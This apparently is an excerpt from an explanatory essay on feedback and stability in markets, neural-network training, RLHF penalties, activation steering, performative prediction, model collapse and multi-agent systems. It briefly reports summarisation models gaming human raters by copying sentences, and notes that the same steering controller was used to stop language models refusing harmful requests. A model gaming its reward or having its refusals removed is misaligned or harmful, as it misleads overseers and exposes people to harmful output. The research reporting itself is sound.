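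Internet senders, by contrast, reduce their rates whenever they detect congestion, so the correction is part of normal operation and continues as long as the congestion does. An equivalent change in the market would have been to design a selling program to slow as the price fell, or to exclude trades among intermediaries when it measured volume.

Regulators instead extended the use of pauses. In June 2010 they began halting trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. An advisory committee to the two agencies later agreed that the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds might be too short if major news had caused the fall, since traders would then need time to work out what the contracts were worth.

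## Keeping the training of a model stable, 2014 to 2026

Training a machine-learning model also depends on repeated corrections whose size somebody has to choose. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by doing arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program measures the network's error on a set of examples as a single number, the loss, and calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises with each parameter. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process thousands of times. Each change alters the gradient that determines the next change, so training is a dynamic system whose state is the set of parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters, and the simplest training method, gradient descent, corrects them all using one setting,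 the step size η, or learning rate.

### The largest safe step

Close to a minimum, the loss along any one direction is roughly ½ax², where x is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature. The gradient is then ax, and one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − η·a·x(t) = (1 − ηa)·x(t)

This is the same rule as for the water bath without delay, with a gain of ηa, so it is stable only if the step size η is less than 2/a.

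In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues illustrated the limit on step size with a loss whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another. The limit is 2/20 = 0.1. With a step size of 0.09, each update multiplies the deviation from the minimum by −0.8 in the steep direction and by 0.91 in the gentle one, so both deviations die out. With a step size of 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. The gentle direction settles slightly faster, but the swings in the steep direction keep growing. In a network with millions of directions, the greatest curvature, called the sharpness, sets the limit.

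Many training programs add momentum, which means that each move includes a fraction β of the previous one. The characteristic equation becomes

z² − (1 + β − ηa)·z + β = 0

and a root reaches −1, the border of stability, when ηa = 2 + 2β. With β = 0.9 the limit on ηa rises from 2 to 3.8. Nesterov's variant of momentum measures the gradient slightly ahead, where the previous move would carry the parameters. Its limit is (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β), or about 1.36 for the same β, so this variant makes the safe range smaller.

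### Curvature that rises to the limit

Cohen and colleagues trained models with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates the loss on all the training examples at every step, and found that the sharpness usually rises during training. An engineer therefore cannot rely on a single measurement of the sharpness to choose a step size that stays below the limit.

In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 photographs with a step of 0.01, for which the limit on the sharpness is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth in the direction of greatest curvature, as the quadratic calculation predicts. After about 215 more steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The swings then stopped growing, although on a quadratic loss they would have continued to grow. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the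 loss fell over the long run while rising and falling from step to step. They named this regime the edge of stability.

They also tested whether the step size was holding the sharpness down. After 6,000 steps at a limit of 200, they cut the step size, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new limit. Because they changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the step size had been holding the sharpness down.

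Training can stay well inside the limit, but it is slow. Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network in a close approximation to infinitely small steps, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The step size would have to be below 0.0009 to be safe at that peak, and training would then take at least 16,622 steps. The same network finished training in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16.

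The rise in sharpness was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With one common type of loss, sharpness fell towards the end of training. The finding strictly applied only to full-batch training, which hardly anyone uses.

### How the swings reduce the curvature

A loss with a minimum across one direction is like a valley, and its sharpness measures how steep the walls are. If the parameters swing a distance x to either side of the valley floor, their loss is higher on average where the valley is narrower. Moving along the valley to a wider part therefore lowers the average loss, especially when x is large. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) derived this in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* by expanding the gradient, and credited the idea to earlier work by Damian. At a distance x from the valley floor, the gradient contains an extra term equal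 to ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness, so each step also reduces the sharpness slightly.

A loss with two parameters, ½·s·x² − s, shows how this works. Here x is the position across the valley and s is the sharpness. The term −s stands for whatever makes the sharpness rise in real networks. Gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηs)·x(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) + η·(1 − ½x(t)²)

With η = 0.1, the limit on s is 20. Suppose s has reached 22 and x is 1. The swings in x grow to about 4.4 in ten steps, but they push s down once x² exceeds 2, and by the tenth step s is about 19.3. The swings then shrink, and s rises again when x² falls below 2. Over a full cycle, s returns to its starting value only if x² averages 2.

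Cohen, Damian and colleagues used the same balance to predict the size of the swings in real networks. They averaged over the swings to obtain a smooth path, which closely followed the actual course of training in several types of network. They derived the path informally, so the evidence for it comes from these comparisons. When several directions reach the limit together, their swings interact and are often chaotic, like the activity in a random network above its stability limit, but the average path remains predictable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues had already rigorously analysed one simple function in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), and explained why training ends with a sharpness just below the limit for that function.

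### Revisions since 2024

Feedback from the swings explains why the sharpness stops at the limit, but not why it rises that far. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approached this through the total fall in the loss. If one step has length d, and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by

−(d²/2η)·(2 − ηr)

Adding this up over a whole run gives

sum of d²·(2/η − r) = 2 × (total fall in the loss)

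If the parameters keep moving, the sum of d² grows without limit. Because the loss can fall by only a limited amount, the average of r, weighted by d², must then approach 2/η. If η is 0.01 and the loss falls by 2 in total, the average curvature along the steps is 200 − 4 = 196 when the squared step lengths add up to 1, and 200 − 1 = 199 when they add up to 4.

The formula is exact for any smooth loss, but the conclusion depends on the parameters continuing to move. If small steps bring a network smoothly to a minimum, the sum of d² stays small and the average curvature can be far below the limit. Litman's argument therefore shows where the curvature has to go if the parameters keep moving, but does not explain why they keep moving in neural networks.

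In 2026, two papers by Jaerin Lee and Kyoung Mu Lee revised the rule. In *The Road Taken*, they trained a five-layer network with thirteen optimizers (rules for turning gradients into parameter updates) and divided the sharpness at which each run levelled off by the predicted limit. For plain gradient descent, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as they increased the step size. For AdaGrad, which scales each parameter's step using its past gradients, it reached 21.

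Lee and Lee attributed the discrepancy to the assumption that the moves follow the direction of greatest curvature. When they used the curvature along the actual move, the typical ratio was close to 1 or below it for every optimizer. But this agreement follows partly from how the ratio is defined. For plain gradient descent, the new ratio is Litman's ηr/2, and the loss falls on exactly those steps where this is below 1. Any run that makes progress must therefore have an average below 1.

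The second paper, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, challenges the idea that sharpness nearly always rises. Lee and Lee trained small image networks with ten optimizers and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to 1. To compare optimizers, they multiplied each step size by the factor by which the optimizer enlarges a constant gradient, which is 10 for ordinary momentum with β = 0.9. With the smallest steps, the sharpness ended lower than it began. With medium steps, it rose by an amount that depended on the network but hardly on the optimizer. The optimizer mattered only with large steps, because it set the limit that the sharpness reached. Each run lasted 200,000 steps, so the runs with small steps progressed much less, and some might have sharpened later.

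In practice, training programs estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which lowers the limit on step size. Suppose that half the batches have a curvature of 4 in some direction and the other half have none. The average curvature is 2, so full-batch training is stable with any step below 1. With a step of 0.6, however, half the batches leave the deviation unchanged and the other half multiply it by 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4, so the deviation grows. Training on these batches is stable only with steps below 0.5.

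Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that in mini-batch training the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient levels off at 2/η, while the full-batch sharpness stays lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation for that gap, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the analysis to momentum.

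Most of these experiments used small networks, because measuring the sharpness of a large one takes too much computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), by a group including researchers at Meta, introduced a measure that requires less computation. Using it, the group reported both the rise in sharpness and the edge of stability in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The effect is therefore less likely to be peculiar to small image networks, though the largest current models are far bigger than those tested.

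### Two learners

When a single network trains alone, its loss function stays the same throughout. When two networks train against each other, each one's updates change the other's loss function, and there may be no step size that keeps training stable.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the best-known example, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in 2014. A generator produces artificial images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes, while adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more of them.

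The smallest version has one parameter on each side. Let every real example be the number 0, let the generator always produce the number x, and let the discriminator give any number v the score y·v. The difference between the scores of the fake and the real example is xy. The discriminator's training increases this over y, and the generator's training decreases it over x. At the equilibrium, x = y = 0, the fake matches the real example and the scores no longer differ. If both learners take a step at the same time,

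x(t+1) = x(t) − η·y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η·x(t)

Squaring and adding the two lines gives (1 + η²)·(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01. After 1,000 steps, the distance itself has grown by a factor of √(1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 145.

With infinitely small steps, the two learners would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A real step follows a straight line tangent to the circle, so it always ends slightly outside. Reducing η to 0.01 and taking ten times as many steps cuts the growth from 145-fold to 1.65-fold, but no positive step size removes it. The effects of x and y on each other are equal and opposite, as in the matched pairs of predators and prey that stay stable in networks of any size, but the learners lack the self-damping that those species had.

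The mathematician Galina Korpelevich published a remedy, the extragradient method, in 1976. Both learners take a trial step, measure the gradient there, and then apply that gradient from their original positions. In the example this gives

x(t+1) = (1 − η²)·x(t) − η·y(t)

y(t+1) = (1 − η²)·y(t) + η·x(t)

The trial step adds damping of η², which outweighs the growth for any η below 1. Optimistic updates have almost the same effect with one gradient calculation per step. The generator's update uses y(t) + [y(t) − y(t−1)], an estimate of the discriminator's next value, and the discriminator's update uses the corresponding estimate for x.

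| Updates with η = 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Both learners at once | 145 times the original |
| One after the other | within about 5 per cent of the original |
| Extragradient | about 1/145 of the original |
| Optimistic | about 1/160 of the original |

In 2018 and 2019, groups led by Constantinos Daskalakis and Gauthier Gidel applied optimistic and extragradient updates to real GANs and reported better images. The guarantees for these updates assume a much simpler loss, so they do not apply to such networks. In 2018, Lars Mescheder and colleagues showed that unmodified GAN training can fail to converge even in a very simple case, and that penalising steep gradients in the discriminator adds the missing damping near the equilibrium. Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and are trained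 without an opposing network.

### A controller for the penalty

The methods so far change how the parameters move. Some training programs also contain a feedback controller in the engineering sense. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace the use of feedback in artificial intelligence back to Wiener and to Ashby's homeostat, and describe all training from human feedback as a control loop, with the language model as the system under control. The analogy is loose, but an early version of this training did contain a controller with an explicit target.

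Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2019 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People compared samples of a language model's text, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the program then trained the language model to obtain high predicted scores. The predictions are reliable only for text similar to what people have judged, so a model that drifts too far can score well with nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

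reward = score − β·log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The average of log(π/ρ) over the new model's texts, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved. If β is too small the model drifts, and if β is too large it barely learns. Since the right value differs between tasks, the program can adjust β itself:

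e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and +0.2

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

If the target is 10 and the divergence is 15, the error of 0.5 is cut to the limit of 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates. The limit on e prevents one unusual batch from changing the penalty abruptly. Ziegler and colleagues called this a proportional controller, but each update multiplies the previous β, so the errors accumulate in its logarithm. The rule therefore acts like the running total that removed the water bath's lasting error.

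After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original's 86 per cent of the time on one stylistic task. That figure measures the whole method, so it doesn't show whether the controller helped. Later work has often omitted the controller. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used a fixed β, and DAPO, a 2025 method for training models to reason, dropped the penalty altogether. Some open-source training libraries still offer the adaptive penalty.

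### Holding a cost at its limit

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel, 2020) used a fuller controller. Its simulated robots earned rewards for reaching goals and incurred costs for hitting hazards, and the average cost had to stay below a limit. The usual approach subtracts a penalty, λ times the cost, from the reward and raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit. The robot's training lowers the penalty while the updates to λ increase it, so the cost tends to swing above and below its limit, as x and y circle their equilibrium.

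Let Δ be the amount by which the latest cost exceeds the limit. Stooke and colleagues set

λ = K_P·Δ + K_I·(running total of Δ) + K_D·(latest rise in the cost)

They used PID control, which is named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The usual approach has only the integral term, so λ is still high when the cost has returned to its limit, and the cost then falls below it. The proportional term falls as soon as the cost does, and the derivative term reacts while the cost is still rising but ignores falls. They set λ to zero whenever it became negative, and did the same with the running total in the integral term.

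The two-learner example shows how much the proportional term can help. Let x be the excess cost and y the running total, measured from its final value. With the integral term alone, steps of 0.1 increase the swings by about 0.5 per cent each time. If the robot's training responds to y + x instead of y, so that K_P is 1, the first line becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1·[y(t) + x(t)]

Both characteristic roots then have a size of √0.91, and the deviation shrinks by about 4.6 per cent a step.

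Stooke and colleagues found smaller overshoots in their simulations and reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a standard set of such tasks. Their controller was also less sensitive to its settings. It remains a standard method in research on constrained reinforcement learning, and the open-source library OmniSafe includes versions of it. But the controller acts on the average across attempts, so a single attempt can still go well over the limit.

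### Correcting a model's activations

A controller can also act on a model after training has finished. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers to these activations to change the model's behaviour. To make the model less abusive, for example, the engineer can run it on toxic and harmless texts, subtract the average activations for the toxic texts from those for the harmless texts, and add the difference.

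Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treated successive layers as successive moments in time. If r(k) is the average difference between the desired and actual activations at layer k, ordinary steering adds a multiple of r(k), which makes it a proportional controller. When each layer disturbs the activations in the same way, some of the difference persists, as in Maxwell's moderators. Nguyen and colleagues added the other two terms:

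u(k) = K_P·r(k) + K_I·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_D·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

In a randomly initialised network of 150 layers, proportional steering left a lasting error. Adding an integral term removed the error but caused a large overshoot, which a derivative term reduced. The proof that the integral term helps applies only when the layers can counteract the disturbance and the gains are small enough. Language models of the size tested have a few dozen layers, so an error has fewer layers in which to settle than in the 150-layer network.

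They then measured how often two language models produced toxic text.

| | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs, no steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Toxic outputs, best proportional version | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| Toxic outputs, PID | 0.51% | 0.72% |
| Score on a general knowledge test, no steering | 53.1 | 65.3 |
| Score on a general knowledge test, PID | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Steering of any kind produces most of the improvement. The extra gain from PID is about as large as the variation between runs for Gemma2-2B, and only slightly larger than that variation for Llama3-8B. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the corrections in advance from average activations, so unlike a thermostat's, they do not respond to errors on the particular text that the model is processing. The method is still at the research stage.

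### Stable runs with bad results

A feedback controller holds a measured quantity near a target, whether or not the target is good. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by using the same controller to stop models from refusing harmful requests. It worked better than the other steering methods they compared, for the same reason it had worked better against toxicity.

A low loss or a high score can be misleading. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise articles, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The people judging the summaries had little time and tended to prefer copied text, perhaps because it was usually accurate. Training had raised the score as intended, so neither a smaller step nor a better-tuned β would have produced real summaries.

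Another of their runs went wrong through a reversed sign, as Ashby's imaginary thermostat did. A programming error made the training favour the texts that people would like least, while the penalty for drifting from the original model still worked in the right direction. Raters had been told to give the lowest marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The team was asleep and discovered the error only when training had finished. The model still wrote fluently because of the penalty, without which it would probably have produced gibberish.

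## Deployed models that act on their own data and on one another, 2020 to 2026

A deployed model can change the data it is later retrained on. A bank may predict which borrowers are likely to default and charge them more interest, and the higher payments then make some of them default. When the bank retrains its model on the new records, those extra defaults seem to confirm the forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, which they called performative. Traffic forecasts are also performative because they change the routes drivers take.

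### Retraining as a feedback loop

Suppose that θ(t) is the default rate, in per cent, that the bank forecasts after retraining its model t times. If the bank forecast no defaults at all, m per cent of borrowers would still default, and each percentage point in the forecast adds ε points to the actual rate. Each retraining sets the forecast to the latest actual rate:

θ(t+1) = m + ε·θ(t)

The forecast stops changing at m/(1 − ε). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that value by ε, the gain of this loop, so the distance shrinks towards zero if ε is between −1 and 1. The table starts from a forecast of zero, with m = 4.

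| ε | Successive forecasts (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 4, 6, 7, 7.5, 7.75 | settles at 8 |
| −0.5 | 0, 4, 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75 | settles at about 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 0, 4, 8.8, 14.6, 21.5, 29.8 | keeps growing |

With ε = 1.2, the tenth retraining would give a forecast above 100 per cent. Real borrowers would have to stop responding so strongly before then, so the forecast would level off at a high value, as the output of a singing amplifier does.

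ε is negative when a forecast makes its own outcome less likely, as when a warning of congestion keeps drivers away. If ε is −1.2, each retraining overshoots, and a deviation of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. The forecaster can correct this by moving only part of the way towards the latest data. Moving a fraction η of the way changes the multiplier from ε to 1 − η(1 − ε), which is −0.1 when ε is −1.2 and η is 0.5. For the bank with ε = 1.2, the multiplier becomes 1 + 0.2η. This is above 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it.

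Even a stable forecast may be a bad result. In the first row of the table, the bank ends with an accurate forecast of an 8 per cent default rate, but the forecast itself causes half of those defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the stable model need not be the most accurate one. In their example, a coin's chance of heads depends on both the forecast and a visible feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts a chance of ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the forecast matches the true chance and the average squared error is 0.1875. At θ = 0.33 the forecast is slightly wrong, but the error falls to 0.1833 because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. A company that minimised its prediction error in such a setting would have a reason to make its customers more predictable.

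### How strongly the data may respond

Real models have many parameters, and their data have many features. Perdomo and colleagues found a condition that covers this general case, using three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. They measured this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
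- The joint smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes. It changes by at most β when either the parameters or a data point moves by 1.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in any direction. If γ is positive, the loss has a single minimum with no flat stretch around it.

They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

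ε < γ/β

The reason is again a gain below 1. If two models are 1 apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. If the loss has a curvature of at least γ, this moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the difference between the two models by no more than εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.8, any difference shrinks to less than a hundredth of its original size within 21 retrainings. For the loss ½(y − θ)², β and γ are both 1, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as for the bank.

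Like the small-gain theorem, this guarantee ignores signs, so some systems that fail the test will still settle. But a general proof needs every one of its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a loss with no curvature for which retraining jumps between −1 and +1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. Neural networks generally fail the convexity condition, so the theorem doesn't cover most models that companies now deploy.

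Forecasts can also become unstable when the data respond to them abruptly. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is ½ or more, which keeps it clear, and otherwise crowd onto it and cause a jam. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome will predict 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and be wrong every time. No stable forecast exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) identifies such discontinuities as a quick route to instability.

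The theory is much firmer than the measurements. Perdomo and colleagues ran simulations with real credit records, but they chose the rule for how loan applicants changed their details in response to the model. The simulations can therefore illustrate the theorem, but they don't measure ε for an actual lender.

### Training on a model's own outputs

Models that generate text or images can affect their successors more directly, because their outputs end up on the web, where developers collect training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when developers train them repeatedly on such material, a process usually called model collapse. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the finding as a loss of the tails of the original distribution, so rare kinds of content disappear first. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) describes a feedback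 loop in which errors compound from one model to the next.

Chance alone can remove rare content. Suppose a training set of 1,000 sentences contains one of an unusual kind, and a model reproduces the frequencies in that set exactly. If the next model is trained on 1,000 sentences generated by the first, the chance that none of them is of the unusual kind is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In that case, neither the next model nor any of its successors would ever produce one.

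A simpler task shows when such errors stay bounded. Each model in a series has to learn a single number, the true average μ of some quantity, from n noisy examples. The first model sees only real examples. If each later model trains only on n outputs of the one before, its estimate is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is a fresh random error. The multiplier on θ(t) is exactly 1, the border of stability. Nothing enlarges the old errors, but nothing corrects them either, so the estimate wanders further and further from μ.

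If a share f of each training set is fresh real data, the rule becomes

θ(t+1) = f·μ + (1 − f)·θ(t) + e(t)

This is the bank's equation with a gain of 1 − f, plus random errors. The real data now pull the estimate back towards μ, and its average squared error settles at 1/(f(2 − f)) times the first model's.

A developer can also keep all the old data and add each model's outputs to it. The tenth model then trains on ten batches, of which only the first is real. Each new batch has less influence on the total, so the variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... and never reaches 1.65.

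| Model in the series | Only the last model's outputs | 10% fresh real data | 50% fresh real data | All earlier data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Limit | none | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The last column matches the remedy in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues. According to *Technohybridism*, they found that collapse can be avoided when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them.

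### Stable but worse

Later work supports this distinction but adds conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. This holds in the example if every training set is the same size. If each set were twice as large as the last, the variance would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which stays below 2 even with no further real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the growth of the training set among the factors that decide the outcome, along with the quality of the first model and the share of real data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a proof about repeated estimates of a normal distribution, whose title states that collapse is avoidable "even as real data vanishes".

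*Screening Collapse* also notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. Some condition is necessary because errors do not always cancel. They partly cancel in the example because they are random, but if every model's outputs were too high by the same amount b, the total error under accumulation would grow by b/2, then b/3, then b/4, and so on, slowly but without limit. A constant share f of real data would hold the total error to roughly b/f.

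For image generators, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the distribution remained stable when 90 per cent of each round's data was fresh. This is reassuring, but 90 per cent is a large share, and developers who collect text from the web may not know how much of their data is fresh.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) contrasts the proofs of stability, which assume an accurate first model and plenty of real data, with a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. At least part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse", a dispute that *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) discusses. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as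 an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, the series with 10 per cent fresh data has collapsed even though it is stable, because its error variance is 5.3 times what natural data would give. The accumulating series does worse still. Its hundredth model has a hundred times as much data as the first, and its error variance is 1.6, when it would be 0.01 if all those data were real.

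*When Does Model Collapse Occur* also considers several models that train on one another's outputs. In the simple example, adding more models does no harm. If every model gets at least a share f of real data, each round multiplies the largest deviation among them by at most 1 − f, apart from new random errors. This is the reasoning behind diagonal dominance, and it holds for any number of models, regardless of which models train on which others' outputs.

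The web is also less closed than these loops. *Technohybridism* points out that people and institutions select which machine-written material persists. Selection could filter out errors, or it could favour whatever is already common, so its effect on stability depends on what people keep.

### Many adapting agents

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or searching the web. When several agents work in the same environment, each one's actions change what the others observe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, devotes a section to the destabilising dynamics that can follow. It treats a group of agents as a nonlinear dynamic system whose variables are the agents' actions and the state of the environment, as well as the agents'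 strategies if they learn.

They describe five kinds of trouble:

1. Feedback loops can run away, as in the market crash of May 2010. The faster the agents act, the less time people have to intervene.
2. Agents that learn from one another may go round in cycles. Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action from its rewards, finds the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent uses it alone. When several use it, it may never settle. In auctions designed to reward honest bids, automatic bidders that keep adjusting can likewise fail to arrive at their true valuations.
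3. Learning can be chaotic. In some models of games this becomes the normal case as the number of agents increases.
4. A small change from outside can alter the behaviour of the whole group abruptly. In one model, changing how much the agents experiment changes the number and stability of the equilibria.
5. Agents may meet partners who behave unlike any they trained with, and those partners may keep changing.

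Most of the evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learning programs. Hammond and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had seen chaos in the most advanced AI systems. They cite one demonstration with large models, in which GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 passed their outputs back and forth. The loop was stable or unstable depending on the starting input.

One of their concerns closely fits the theory of large networks. If a vast number of agents run on a handful of models, they may respond to the same signal in the same way. May's limit for random networks would then be far too high, because it assumes that effects partly cancel. A large population of similar agents may therefore be less stable than their different names and owners suggest.

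Their proposed safeguards include enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, and limits on how many agents interact or how often they learn. They also suggest preventing the agents from all updating at once. In a simple example, 100 agents share two servers, with 60 on the first and 40 on the second. If every agent moves to whichever server was less busy at the last reading, all 100 go to the second, then all return to the first, and they keep switching indefinitely. If only five agents may leave the busier server after each reading, the loads go to 55 and 45, then to 50 and 50, and stay there.

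### Errors in teams

Experiments can show whether a coordinator reduces errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompts, tools and computing budget were the same throughout.

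In an independent team, the agents work without seeing one another's results, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrating agent divides the work and checks the results. Decentralised agents debate with one another, and hybrid teams have an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

| Arrangement | Average success | Error rate relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification | Extra turns of reasoning |
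|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |

Kim and colleagues used logs of the agents' work to estimate trace-level amplification, a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Their estimates were 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The higher figure doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the table give slightly lower values. In their statistical model of performance, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own once they allowed for the other measures of coordination.

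*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Suppose n agents each handle one part of a task, each fails independently with probability p, and any single failure spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times p. If each agent fails one time in ten, a team of three fails 27 per cent of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one agent. The main comparisons used teams of at most four agents, so in this model a team could fail at most four times as often as a single agent.

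By the same calculation, if an orchestrator catches three-quarters of the errors, each agent's chance of spoiling the result falls to 2.5 per cent and the team's to 7.3 per cent, below the single agent's 10 per cent. Kim and colleagues did find fewer logical contradictions and omissions in centralised teams.

A team's performance also depends heavily on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for a single agent, because their agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.0 per cent for independent teams. Crafting a wall in that game takes three steps in a fixed order, so splitting the work produced messages and redundant subtasks. Across the six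 sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

### Later results on coordination

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 have circulated widely. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites both from an earlier version of the study by Kim and colleagues, with 180 combinations, and uses them to justify its own central coordinator. The same figures appear in the larger version, but this isn't an independent replication because Kim and colleagues treated them as constants for each arrangement.

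*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in a group of agents and recorded what share adopted it over time. The error spread one step at a time in teams that pass work down a chain, but it can spread much faster in more densely connected groups once the growth factor, the average number of other agents each mistaken agent convinces, exceeds 1. Suppose each agent that holds the error passes it to three others, and each accepts it with a probability of 0.4. One mistaken agent then produces 1.2 more on average, those produce 1.44, and the error spreads until few agents are left to convince. If better checking lowers the probability to 0.3, the factor is 0.9 and the error usually dies out.

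Errors can add up across independent agents, but they can't multiply, because no agent sees another's output. Communication lets agents correct one another, but it also lets one agent's error spread to others and multiply. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to errors and uses the results to predict how strongly a team will spread them. Its predictions identify which teams spread errors more than others, so designers may be able to compare arrangements before building them.

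Using more capable models may not remove the problem. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to the persuasive reasons that capable models give, which make the others more likely to defer, even to a mistake.

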